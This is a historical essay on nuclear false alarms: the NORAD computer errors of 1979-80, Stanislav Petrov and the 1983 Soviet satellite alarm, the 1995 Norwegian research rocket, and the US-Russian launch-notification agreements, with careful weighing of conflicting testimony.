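NORAD's staff had also been unable to see what their own computers were sending. On 3 June, SAC's display, which was fed by NORAD, showed missiles while the screens at NORAD showed none. Engineers then gave NORAD's staff a display of outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded if the system transmitted a warning containing missile numbers. NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning himself. Requiring his approval may have been the most useful safeguard against a malfunctioning computer, but it added another human decision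 when there was almost no time for one.

The last change was at SAC, where the duty controller no longer had to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors first. This comparison takes much less time than waiting for a radar that cannot yet detect the missiles, because the satellite data are already on another screen. It was probably the cheapest of the repairs, and it would have prevented the alert of the bomber crews on 3 June.

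### What the two inquiries blamed

Hart and Goldwater thought the government's rules for buying computers were a large part of the trouble. NORAD's system was conceived in 1968 but did not come into use until 1979. The military bought warning computers under the same procedures as payroll computers, and the senators believed this guaranteed delay and obsolescence. They wanted Congress to exempt missile warning from the rules.

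GAO disagreed, and had the better evidence. Buying the 427M had taken 34 months, which was normal, and the delay came from making it work. GAO expected the whole project to take 155 months, against about 64 for a typical system. It blamed divided management and an order from the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force that NORAD use standard military computers, which were inadequate for the task. GAO found no law, policy or regulation that had caused the false alarms. New computers bought quickly would have had the same weakness if NORAD had kept putting missile counts in its test messages.

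Blaming the chip also seems mistaken, because by 1980 the 427M consisted of 84 computers running more than ten million software instructions, and some part of a system that size will always be about to break. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, Sagan argued that defence officials preferred blaming a 46-cent chip or a man with a tape to admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly. The record of the test computer supports him, since NORAD had identified the danger and asked for the money before the accident.

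### Brown's human safeguards

Brown told Carter that there could be more false alarms. On 13 June 1980 he conceded, in a passage Time magazine later quoted, that the automated parts of the system "may generate ambiguous or misleading indications". In July he warned that "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert". He relied on what he called human safeguards, the people who read the data and decide what to do. Because of them, he wrote, there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information.

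The events support a weaker claim. Human judgement did catch every one of these errors quickly, but it worked because people had a second source of data that the faulty computer had not touched. At SAC, that source was a separate line from the satellites. Without it, an officer looking at NORAD's display would have been suspicious on 3 June, but perhaps not on 9 November. "No chance" was also a strong phrase from a man who had told Carter the previous November that the system "corrects errors" before they can build up dangerously, and who by June, according to the National Security Archive, was calling the situation "very serious".

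Odom drew a different conclusion from the same events. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged Brzezinski in June 1980 to set up an outside commission, because the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone". He suggested James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, as chairman, partly because this would keep a prominent critic of Carter quiet over the summer. He compared the American war plan with the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He argued that, beyond better computers, the president needed forces and communications that could survive a very large attack, so that he could respond at a time of his own choosing and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

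In this view, a more reliable warning system was worth having but would not solve the basic problem, because the president would still have to act on its warnings within minutes. The State Department's Office of the Historian credits the alarms with sharpening the administration's concern about command and control. Odom (1980) reported in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* that by mid-July Carter's domestic policy adviser, Stuart Eizenstat, thought it might help politically if the White House appeared to be in charge of a study.

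### Keeping assessment apart from response

Hart and Goldwater made one recommendation about who should decide what. Several Air Force commands shared responsibility for the warning system, and most of the officials the senators spoke to wanted a single commander to have it. SAC was an obvious candidate, but it also ran the bombers and the ICBMs, so its commander would have had to judge whether an attack was real while also being responsible for saving his own forces from it.

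The senators favoured combining the management of equipment and money, but advised against combining the job of deciding whether the country was under attack with the job of responding. They wrote that both jobs would be done at a time of "incredible tension and pressure" and that each involved different considerations. Nobody they asked had disagreed with keeping the two jobs separate, but the senators acknowledged that there had been "little or no formal study" of the question and wanted someone to find out whether the intuitive answer was correct.

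The alarms offer some evidence that separate commands can correct each other's mistakes, but only if each receives data that does not pass through the other's computers. On 3 June SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no bombers to protect, and were correctly told that there was no attack. Bomber crews still started their engines, because the controller's instructions at the time were to order this on any indication of attack. On 9 November NORAD, the command responsible for assessment, had the false attack on its own display. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon found the first anomalies slightly sooner than NORAD did, according to Brown's timings, because they could compare that display with the sensors.

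## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

The evidence for the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is mostly testimony, whereas the American alarms produced a Senate report, an audit and many secret memos. Accounts of what happened in the satellite control centre depend largely on the memory of Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, who described the night in interviews from the 1990s until at least 2015. A few retired generals have commented on his account, sometimes critically. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) uses physics and orbits that anyone can check to reconstruct what probably triggered the false alarm, and notes that some Russians still denied there had been one.

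### How Oko detected missiles

Soviet radars could give leaders as much as 15 minutes' warning of an attack. The Oko ("eye") satellites were supposed to extend that to perhaps 30 minutes by detecting missiles soon after launch. American warning satellites look down on the Earth, where sunlight reflected from clouds and snow makes a rocket's heat harder to detect. Soviet engineers tried to avoid this problem by having Oko look from the side.

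Each Oko satellite circled the Earth every 12 hours on an elongated orbit, about 1,200 kilometres up at its lowest point and 32,000 at its highest. It moved slowest near the highest point, so it spent most of its time high up. Once a day that point lay over northern Europe, where the satellite saw the American missile fields close to the edge of the Earth's disc. A missile rising from one of them would soon stand out against black space.

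The grazing angle also weakened reflected sunlight, which had to cross a long stretch of the lower atmosphere to reach the satellite. Forden and colleagues believe a filter strengthened this effect by admitting only a narrow band of infrared, at either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. Burning rocket fuel produces water vapour and carbon dioxide. Both gases radiate strongly at 2.7 micrometres when hot, and carbon dioxide also radiates strongly at 4.3. In the cold atmosphere the same gases absorb sunlight at those wavelengths, so the Earth should look dark through the filter and an exhaust plume should look bright.

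The atmosphere also hides the missile at first. At 2.7 micrometres the satellite could not detect it until it had climbed 10 to 15 kilometres, and at 4.3 micrometres not until it had climbed 30 to 40. The designers gave up roughly the first minute of warning to reduce false alarms.

### Sunlight near the equinox

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was monitoring the United States from near the top of its orbit. Forden and colleagues calculate that a line from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, extended into space, would have hit the sun. They guess that scattered high clouds were over Malmstrom. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the equinox the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. High clouds also sit above much of the air that was supposed to absorb the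 glare. The computer reported a series of launches as successive clouds caught the light.

The clouds are the weak part of this explanation, because the three analysts inferred them and cited no weather record. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, gives a later Russian explanation that blamed the software for failing to handle reflections of the sun properly. The two accounts are compatible, since the sun could have caused the false signal and the software could have failed to reject it.

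Oko was also new. It began limited operations in 1978 and went on combat duty in 1982, after years of trouble with spacecraft and software. Of the first 13 satellites, only seven worked for more than 100 days. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the system entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. If so, September 1983 was its first autumn equinox on duty. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, suggests the alignment may not have occurred before in the system's operational life.

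The satellites took turns, so no second satellite was watching Montana from another angle. Podvig's list of launches and lifetimes implies that seven were working that September and that the two most recent, launched in April and July, had already failed. In March 1984 the Soviet Union put a satellite of the same type into geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. From over the Atlantic it could watch the same missile fields from a second angle, and a reflection that dazzled one satellite would be unlikely to dazzle the other. Forden and colleagues interpret this launch as a response to the alarm. The timing is consistent with that, but six months is quick for a space programme, and planners may have scheduled the launch before the alarm.

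### The night at Serpukhov-15

The satellites sent their images in real time to Serpukhov-15, a secret control centre about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow. Petrov was 44 and deputy head of the department of combat algorithms. He spent most of his time improving Oko's software but also regularly worked 12-hour shifts in the control room, so he probably knew the system's faults better than most duty officers.

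A siren sounded and a large red screen lit up with the word "launch". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled sitting still for a few seconds, staring at the screen. A minute later the siren went off again, and the system then reported a third, fourth and fifth missile. The computers changed their alert from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov said his team was close to panic.

The system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Petrov said that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer reported it, and he found it suspicious that this one had passed them all. His suspicion was reasonable, because no number of checks on data from one satellite can confirm a launch as a second sensor could. NORAD's "high confidence" in October 1979 had been misleading for a related reason.

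Petrov had one other source, a group of operators who watched the satellite's pictures directly. They told him they could see no missiles. The BBC calls them "satellite radar operators", but they were more likely using the smaller auxiliary telescopes that Podvig describes, which gave a wide view of the Earth in infrared and visible light. Their pictures came from the same satellite as the alarm, so this was a partial check at best, but it let people check the detection software by looking at images it had not interpreted.

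Petrov told his superiors by telephone that the alarm was false. He did so two minutes after it began, according to a statement to the news agency TASS. He then had to wait, and he told the BBC that after 23 minutes he realised nothing had happened.

### His reasons

He most often cited the number of missiles. His training had taught him to expect a massive strike, and Forden quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". This was sound reasoning about ICBMs, since five could not have disarmed the Soviet Union and would have invited retaliation from everything that survived. But it worked only because the false attack was implausibly small. The simulated strike of November 1979 would have badly misled an officer who relied on the size of the attack.

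The new system's record also justified his distrust of it. The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence than it looks. Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), an Associated Press interview, and Physics Today both list it among his grounds, but the radars could detect a missile from Montana only in about the last 15 minutes of its half-hour flight. Two minutes after the alarm, they would have shown nothing whether or not the missiles were real. The absence of radar tracks became strong evidence only about 15 minutes after the alarm, long after he had made his decision.

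Petrov told the BBC and the Associated Press that he had put the odds of the alarm being real at 50-50, yet he reported it as false. A superior officer would have heard a firm judgement from the specialist on duty, with no hint of his doubt.

### How the interviews compare

Petrov almost certainly called army headquarters and reported a malfunction, although some accounts say he refused to report the alarm at all. The BBC article says first that he decided not to tell his superiors and later that he made the call, which the Associated Press and TASS interviews both include. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may also have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov's later account suggests that officers there were calling him for more information. Petrov therefore gave his superiors an assessment of an alarm they may already have known about.

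*The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article from the Russian nuclear policy institute PIR Center, gives the most hostile reading of Petrov's interviews. It finds that his story kept changing on three points and takes this as a sign of embellishment.

In some interviews Petrov said that he was forbidden to use information from the operators watching the satellite images, and in others that it helped him decide. Both statements can be true. The rules, as he explained them to the BBC, required a decision based on the computer's output, but a man who is wondering whether the computer is wrong will naturally listen to the people who can see the images.

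Petrov's claim about a red button is harder to defend. He told a Russian newspaper that the control post had one, under a sealed metal cap, with no wires connected to it. Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, told the PIR Center that Serpukhov-15 never had such a button. The button Petrov described could not have launched anything, so the disagreement bears on his reliability as a witness but not on how dangerous that night was.

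Petrov also gave several reasons for leaving the army, including his wife's health, the logbook and the investigators' search for a scapegoat. More than one of these could be true. The PIR Center says, without giving a source, that the army discharged him for disclosing the incident without permission. It also dates the first public mention to a 1993 interview with General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence troops. By all accounts, Petrov had kept quiet until then, even with his wife.

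The PIR Center overlooks a fourth inconsistency. The title of the TASS article it cites, published in 2018 after Petrov's death, translates as "I will not be the instigator of the Third World War", and the film about him gives him a similar thought. But Petrov told the Associated Press in 2015 that he had had no time to think about that, because he was trying to decide how far to trust the computer. This less heroic version is more believable, partly because it contradicted the film when it was about to open in American cinemas.

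Petrov's account of his state of mind varied more than his account of events. In 1999 he told David Hoffman of the Washington Post about a "funny feeling in my gut". *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) repeats the phrase. In later interviews he gave more reasons. He may have been explaining an intuition he had never put into words, or making it neater afterwards, and nobody can now tell which. The five missiles, the quick call and the false alarm stay the same in every version. Votintsev's disclosure supports the basic story, as does a semi-official Russian history. That history dates the alarm to July 1983, probably by mistake, and describes the defence minister rebuking the system's chief designer.

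### What happened to Petrov

Petrov believed that those who investigated the alarm afterwards wanted to blame him to avoid admitting that the army had rushed a flawed system into service. He received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. In Aviacionline's *El hombre que salvó al mundo*, he said that he had no hand free to write because he was holding an intercom in one and a telephone in the other.

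Petrov received no reward and no severe punishment. The army moved him to a less responsible post, he retired early, and he suffered a nervous breakdown towards the end of his career. He later received two awards from abroad, one from the Association of World Citizens in 2006 and the Dresden Prize in 2013. He died on 19 May 2017 in Fryazino, outside Moscow, and the public learned of his death only months later.

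### Who stood above him

Neither Petrov nor the people he telephoned could launch missiles. According to the PIR Center, the duty officer at Serpukhov-15 had to report an alarm to the main centre for missile attack warning, where officers compared it with data from the rest of the warning system, mainly the radars. If they confirmed a launch, they informed the supreme commander and the defence minister, who would decide how to respond. Podvig counts at least three levels between the satellite centre and a decision: the command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces, and then the General Staff.

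Sources disagree about how much judgement Petrov was supposed to exercise. Forden and colleagues write that his centre was supposed to validate satellite warnings, while the PIR Center says that analysis was not among his duties. If the PIR Center is right, he exceeded his authority by calling the alarm false. Petrov partly agreed, telling the BBC that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, trained to give and obey orders, and that any of them would have passed the alarm on as real.

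If one of them had been on shift, the main centre would have received an alarm marked with the highest reliability and no objection from Serpukhov-15. It would then have checked the radars. The first of these, on the Kola Peninsula and in Latvia, had been in service since 1970 and were designed to detect missiles from American territory. They should have tracked any warheads within about 15 minutes. When they found none, the officers would have had good reason to reject the alarm, with perhaps another 15 minutes left. War would have started only if Soviet leaders had launched before the radars could check the alarm, on the evidence of one new satellite, or had still believed the alarm after the radars found nothing.

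### Whether he prevented a war

The popular claim is that Soviet leaders might well have retaliated. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) says that Petrov "almost certainly averted a nuclear disaster". The paper is careless and describes Oko as a radar system, but Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer who knew much more about the subject, took a similar view. In November 2000 he told Dateline NBC that this was the closest the world had come to accidental nuclear war, a remark reprinted by Bright Star Sound, a website honouring Petrov. Blair reasoned that the top leaders would retaliate if subordinates told them an attack was under way and left them a couple of minutes to decide.

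Podvig thinks that Petrov did the right thing but did not save the world. In his view, the Soviet Union had planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. In the 1980s it was working towards launching some missiles while others were already under attack, but even under that plan it would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory. An accepted alarm could at most have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the forces to retaliate. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars. Lata says that the satellites were still on trial in 1983 and outside the control loop, so their alarms could not have led to a launch. This is hard to reconcile with Podvig's date of 1982 for their combat duty.

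Dvorkin and Podvig describe different safeguards, since radar would track incoming missiles many minutes before any exploded. Either safeguard would have kept this alarm from leading to a launch. Blair's argument assumes that leaders would have skipped both and that someone would have told them an attack was certain. Petrov's call made such a report less likely. But Podvig's confidence depends on leaders following their plans in an emergency none of them had faced, and he concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

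Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* contains the fullest account of the night. According to the PIR Center, he treats it as one of the outstanding episodes of the Cold War. That judgment does not depend on Petrov alone having prevented a war. Korducki (2025), who retells the story from Hoffman's book in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, considers it unlikely that Petrov did so single-handedly.

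The political tensions of that autumn make Blair's fear more reasonable. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that they suspected of spying. Yuri Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, had said in a speech as KGB chairman that the agency's main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018). Documents in the same collection show that senior people in the Politburo, the military and the intelligence services feared a Western first strike, though to varying degrees. Many accounts also cite the NATO exercise Able Archer, but it took place in November, so it could have affected Soviet thinking in September only as an upcoming event. Andropov was thus inclined to take a warning seriously, but he had reason to fear a massive surprise strike, and five missiles did not look like one.

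Petrov probably did not prevent a war, because several other people would have had to make worse mistakes than the one he avoided. He probably did prevent a dangerous quarter of an hour in which Soviet commanders might have begun preparing their forces to retaliate. The PIR Center's conclusion that the moment was routine is as hard to believe as the legend that he prevented a war.

The small number of false launches also protected Petrov's superiors from a mistaken response. Forden argues that if the reflections had produced hundreds, the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake. Nothing in the known fault limited the count to five. With hundreds on the screen, Petrov would have lost his best reason for doubt, and his superiors would have seen the kind of attack Oko was designed to detect. The only contrary evidence would have come from the operators whose pictures Petrov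 was required to ignore, until the radars had time to confirm that no missiles were coming.

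## The Norwegian rocket of 1995

Stanislav Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm partly because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews reported only one, and the alert may have reached President Boris Yeltsin. The supposed missile was a research rocket that American and Norwegian scientists had launched around dawn from Andøya, an island off north-western Norway, to study the northern lights.

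Russia has never released official details of the alert. Yeltsin spoke about it the next day, and officers, designers and officials have given accounts since, but nobody has published a log. The best evidence comes from Forden and colleagues, who compared the rocket's flight with that of an American Trident, a submarine-launched missile, and worked out what the radars would have detected. Their comparison explains convincingly why an alarm went off, but is much less useful for working out what anyone in Moscow did next.

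### How the rocket resembled a Trident

The Black Brant XII had four stages and used surplus American rocket engines. Norway had launched 607 scientific rockets since 1962, all of them smaller, according to a Washington Post article by David Hoffman that Senator Pat Roberts put into the Congressional Record (*NATO Expansion*, 1998). *A Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022) gives the planned flight second by second. The last column below adds the comparison with a Trident that Postol had made earlier with Forden and Podvig.

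| Seconds after launch | Height (km) | Event | On Russian radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 7 | Second stage burns out | Nothing, because the first two stages never rise high enough |
| 55 | 58 | Third stage burns out | Still below the radar's horizon |
| 65 | 79 | Nose cone comes off | A Trident sheds its own at a similar height and speed |
| 70 | 90 | Third stage separates and coasts upwards | Trails the rocket as a Trident's spent first stage would |
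| 74 to 93 | 99 to 156 | Fourth stage burns | Matches a Trident's second stage under power |
| 698 | 1,383 | Highest point | |
| 1,343 | 0 | Payload falls into the sea, 1,829 km from Andøya | |

The rocket may have flown a little higher than planned, since EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, gives a peak of 1,453 kilometres.

The radars could detect the rocket's height and speed but not its shape. Forden and colleagues think it nearly certain that someone had programmed the radar computers to raise an alarm at this sequence of signals. They inferred this without seeing Russian data, but Anatoly Sokolov, the commander of the radar forces, gave a similar account soon after the event, explaining that civilian and nuclear missiles "look practically the same" early in flight.

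Sokolov also said that on a flatter path the rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometres, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is less than 2,000 kilometres from Andøya, so on his figure the rocket could have flown well past it. But it was climbing steeply northwards. Its last motor stopped after 93 seconds, and from then on a radar crew could estimate where it would come down. An officer told the newspaper Izvestia in 1997 that the crew had quickly seen it was heading for Spitsbergen, in the Arctic.

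### Why a missile flying away could seem threatening

A missile could help an attack on Russia by carrying a nuclear weapon that explodes far above the atmosphere and blocks radar. The explosion's X-rays and gamma rays strip electrons from the air 60 to 80 kilometres up, and this layer then absorbs radar signals. In July 1962 the American test Starfish set off 1.4 megatons at a height of about 400 kilometres and lit the sky over Honolulu, nearly 800 miles away, for many minutes. Postol says a radar searching behind such an explosion could detect nothing for tens of minutes. Russian early-warning radars were especially vulnerable because their designers had chosen frequencies that warheads reflect strongly, which are also the frequencies such an explosion blocks best.

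The rocket's course made this fear more specific. According to NASA's tracking data, the rocket flew directly across the route that Minuteman missiles would take from their main bases to Moscow. A Trident on that course might have been carrying several warheads meant to explode at high altitude. The explosions would have prevented the radars from measuring a subsequent attack by land-based missiles or by submarines in the North Atlantic.

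Petrov's argument about numbers was therefore no help in 1995, because an attack of this kind would begin with a single missile.

The satellites were more reassuring. Russia had its full set of nine Oko satellites, which would have reported a mass launch from the American missile fields within minutes. An attacker has no reason to blind a radar unless other missiles are coming, and Minutemen would have had to launch at about the same time as the rocket to arrive during the blackout. Forden and colleagues conclude that the absence of a launch must have persuaded Russian leaders that this was probably not the start of a coordinated attack.

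Data from the Oko satellites could rule out an attack by Minuteman missiles but not one by submarines, because the satellites could not see missiles launched from the oceans. The submarines' Trident missiles were more capable than Minutemen. A Trident fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after radar first detected it, and most of Russia's missile fields would have come under attack within minutes of that. One fired from the Pacific could have arrived without warning, since neither radars nor satellites covered that approach.

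This gap may explain why the alert went on so long. Forden and colleagues cite later reports that Russian leaders followed the rocket for roughly ten minutes, until it was near its highest point. That fits the flight plan, in which the rocket would have come into radar view a little over a minute after launch and peaked about ten and a half minutes later. Postol's slides map the blackout from a one-megaton explosion at 1,350 kilometres, very close to that peak. If officers were worried about an explosion there, learning that the rocket would fall near Spitsbergen would not have reassured them much, and they would have had to watch until it passed its peak. Nobody involved has confirmed this, but it would explain why the alert lasted ten minutes even though the crew quickly recognised the rocket's course.

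Ten minutes is also about as long as a Trident missile launched from the Atlantic would have needed to reach Moscow. A real attack from there would have hit the city before Russian leaders ended the alert. To launch before that, they would have had to decide while the rocket was still climbing. Postol estimates that Russia would need 7 to 13 minutes to detect an attack, confer briefly and launch, while radar would give it 7 or 8 minutes of warning.

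### Who was told in Moscow

Hoffman's account of the alert relies heavily on Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of the Russian nuclear briefcase. Devyanin said the radar operators knew they could be reprimanded for a panicky false alarm. But they also remembered 1987, when Mathias Rust, a young German, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square, to the lasting embarrassment of the military. The rocket could also reach the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula in five or six minutes. So they reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination.

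The general on duty also decided it was safer to pass the alert on than to risk being blamed for a disaster. The alert went from his terminal through the command network to three briefcases, held by Yeltsin, the defence minister Pavel Grachev and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov. The three men talked by telephone and watched the rocket's track on their screens. The briefcases only transmit permission to launch, and the General Staff controls the launch itself.

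Petrov had kept his uncertainty from his superiors. In 1995, if Devyanin is right, each level of command passed its uncertainty up to the next. That was reasonable for each person, but it meant the decision went to the man with the least time and technical knowledge.

Accounts differ on whether the alarm reached Yeltsin that morning. Yeltsin said on 26 January that he had "yesterday used for the first time" his black suitcase, contacted his generals at once and followed the rocket from beginning to end. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) presents this statement alongside later accounts, several of which cast doubt on it. Podvig told the site that the alarm probably reached the early-warning army's command centre but was "highly unlikely" to have reached Yeltsin. He found it quite plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin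 the next day.

Yeltsin had reason to make the episode look important. Russia's war in Chechnya was going badly, and the Kommersant reporter Veronika Kutsilo suggested within two days that he was reminding the West of his half-forgotten nuclear briefcase. The forces that ran the warning system also had a motive, because the Strategic Missile Forces were trying to take parts of it from them.

None of this proves that the scene was staged, since politicians also publicize real events. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the system had activated automatically up to the briefcase, and that officials had assessed the situation and lowered the alert within minutes. Postol (2015), writing in the Boston Globe on the twentieth anniversary, treated it as known that the military called Yeltsin and kept him informed while the rocket climbed, but described the rest as a subject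 of "extensive speculation". Yeltsin was probably involved that day, but the evidence is his own word and the accounts of people who were not in the room.

The claim that Yeltsin nearly launched has less support. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control specialist, wrote in 2013 that "we believe" senior officers told Yeltsin he had to fire. According to a 2018 Russian newspaper article, he was offered the option of retaliating and declined to hurry. Cirincione's "we believe" suggests that he had no record of the conversation, and neither Yeltsin's statement nor Hoffman's reporting includes such advice.

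Accounts of the wider alert are easier to reconcile. Bruce Blair told Hoffman that the strategic forces received a signal to increase their combat readiness, while Sokov had heard that the alert never reached launch crews at the missile bases. They could both be right if the signal stopped at higher headquarters. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that it was "not a full strategic alert" but a greater degree of "strategic inquisitiveness". That description seems reasonable for an event that lasted ten minutes.

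### A near miss or a system that worked

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the alert "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Vladimir Dvorkin, who then directed a Russian military research institute, saw no danger, "none at all". He thought a civilised leader might be unable to order a launch even on warning of a massive attack, and that nobody would order one over a single missile. Podvig adds that the Russian system is not designed to launch in response to a single missile. When asked to rate the danger, Podvig gave it perhaps three out of ten.

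The opinions do not divide neatly by nationality. In 2014 the Russian army's newspaper, Krasnaya Zvezda, wrote that the rocket had put the world at risk of a nuclear exchange. But the newspaper was praising the radar station that had tracked the rocket, so it had a reason to make the danger sound greater.

The Russian defence has a good deal of truth in it. The radar detected a real object that looked like a weapon, the officers reported it, and somebody compared the report with other evidence and ended the alert. The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were much worse failures, because the computers reported missiles that did not exist. But the Russian success depended on working satellites and calm relations with Washington that week. Postol told Hoffman that the incident showed people "on a high state of alert, when there is not a crisis", and asked him to imagine the same event during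 a crisis.

Forden and colleagues reported that by 2000 most of the Oko satellites had failed or were drifting out of position, and the rest could monitor the American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day. In the remaining hours, a rocket like the Black Brant would have set off the same alarm, and Russia would have had no Oko data to check it against. Russia had also lost an important radar station in Latvia. It began launching the Tundra satellites to replace Oko in 2015 and had four in orbit by 2020. Postol believes that they still observe only the edge of the Earth's disc and so miss most of the oceans. Dvorkin and two Russian colleagues have responded to such criticism by insisting that Russia can detect a nuclear attack in time.

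### The letter from Oslo

On 21 December 1994, Norway's Foreign Ministry notified neighbouring countries, including Russia, that the rocket would launch between 15 January and 10 February, depending on the weather. Earlier notices of this kind had reached the Russian radar crews, but this one got lost in the bureaucracy. "We were not informed," Sokolov said.

Nobody has established exactly where Norway's letter stopped. The usual account is that it reached the Russian Foreign Ministry, which did not pass it to the General Staff. An unnamed Russian general told the press that Norway had asked for seafarers to be informed, and that the ministry's officials took the request literally and informed only them. His story may be too neat, but it describes a common failure, in which an office carries out a request without considering who else needs to know.

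Even if the letter had been delivered, it would have left some doubt. It gave a 27-day window and no exact time, because the scientists were waiting for suitable weather. An officer who had read it would still have had to judge whether the object on his screen was the expected rocket, but he would have had a harmless explanation to test, and the launch site would have matched. Devyanin objected to the whole arrangement, saying that "the safety of mankind should not depend on anyone's carelessness."

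### Agreements for explaining the unexpected

By 1995 Washington and Moscow had spent more than twenty years making agreements to keep each side from misreading the other's accidents or tests, but none of these agreements required anyone to tell Russia about a Norwegian research rocket.

The first was the 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side pledged to maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and agreed to tell the other at once about dangerous accidents or unidentified objects on warning systems. Each side must also give advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Norway is not a party, so this duty did not apply to the launch from Andøya.

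In principle, the clause on unidentified objects applied to Russia. But it takes effect only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and officers who expect to settle the matter in a few minutes can reasonably decide that there is no such risk. Hoffman's account mentions no message from Moscow to Washington that morning. The agreement has no end date and should still bind both governments in 2026.

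A protocol of September 1976 was meant to speed up such messages. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) reproduces the text. For six kinds of emergency, either side could send the word ATOM and a three-digit number over the hotline, which was a teletype link. The other side already held the full message that each number stood for.

| Code | Meaning | What the receiver must do |
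|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained event may have involved a nuclear detonation | Send information as it sees fit |
| ATOM 222 | The sender's warning systems have detected unidentified objects | Send what it knows urgently |
| ATOM 333 | The sender has detected interference with its warning systems or their communications | Send what it knows urgently |
| ATOM 444 | The sender's own non-nuclear missile has gone astray beyond its territory | Send information as it sees fit |
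| ATOM 555 | The sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and wants an explanation | Send what it knows urgently |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and the other side might misread the sender's actions | Send information as it sees fit |

The coded question ATOM 222 fitted the situation of January 1995 exactly, and Washington could have answered it well, since NASA was a partner in the launch. But the answer might not have reached Moscow in time. The Pentagon estimated in 1977 that a message of two or three sentences, already approved by the president, could reach Moscow within five minutes. Translating official messages from Moscow had taken about ten minutes. The code meant the question needed no translation, but the reply had to be in ordinary language. If Moscow's translators were no quicker, the reply might have taken fifteen minutes, while a Trident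 missile launched from the Atlantic could arrive in less than ten. A short reply or modern equipment would have reduced the delay.

The protocol took effect in March 1977 and may have stayed entirely secret until the Carter library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). It is unclear whether the hotline still uses the codes.

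In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices for exchanging routine notices. Under a protocol circulated at the United Nations, the launch notices required by the 1971 agreement go through these centers. A 1988 agreement, whose text the Federation of American Scientists also publishes, requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, launch area and area of impact. It covers tests that stay over the launching country's own territory, which the 1971 agreement left out, but not research rockets or launches by other countries.

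The 1988 agreement is probably still working, though there is little public confirmation from 2026. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, but said it would keep giving notice of launches under the 1988 agreement. New START expired on 5 February 2026. The same day, TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* quoted Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst, as calling the exchange essential. He described it as a New START procedure, but the 1988 agreement requires notification whether or not New START is in force.

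Relations between the two parties to the agreement are poor. They did agree to restore a high-level military dialogue, suspended since 2021, on the day New START ended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). But six months later, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian business daily Kommersant, reported that Washington had declined to discuss Moscow's proposal to keep the treaty's limits.

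In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least a day's notice of long-range missile tests and space launches. Russia's Foreign Ministry rejected the call as unfounded, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). Russia was rejecting a rule for all states, so this does not show that it has stopped sending its own notices to Washington.

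All these arrangements depend on one government believing what another tells it, which would be hardest during a crisis. Forden and colleagues discuss a proposal to send filtered American satellite data to Moscow, at a cost of roughly $5 million over the first five years. They ask whether Russian leaders would trust the United States to send accurate data if it were launching a surprise attack on Russia.

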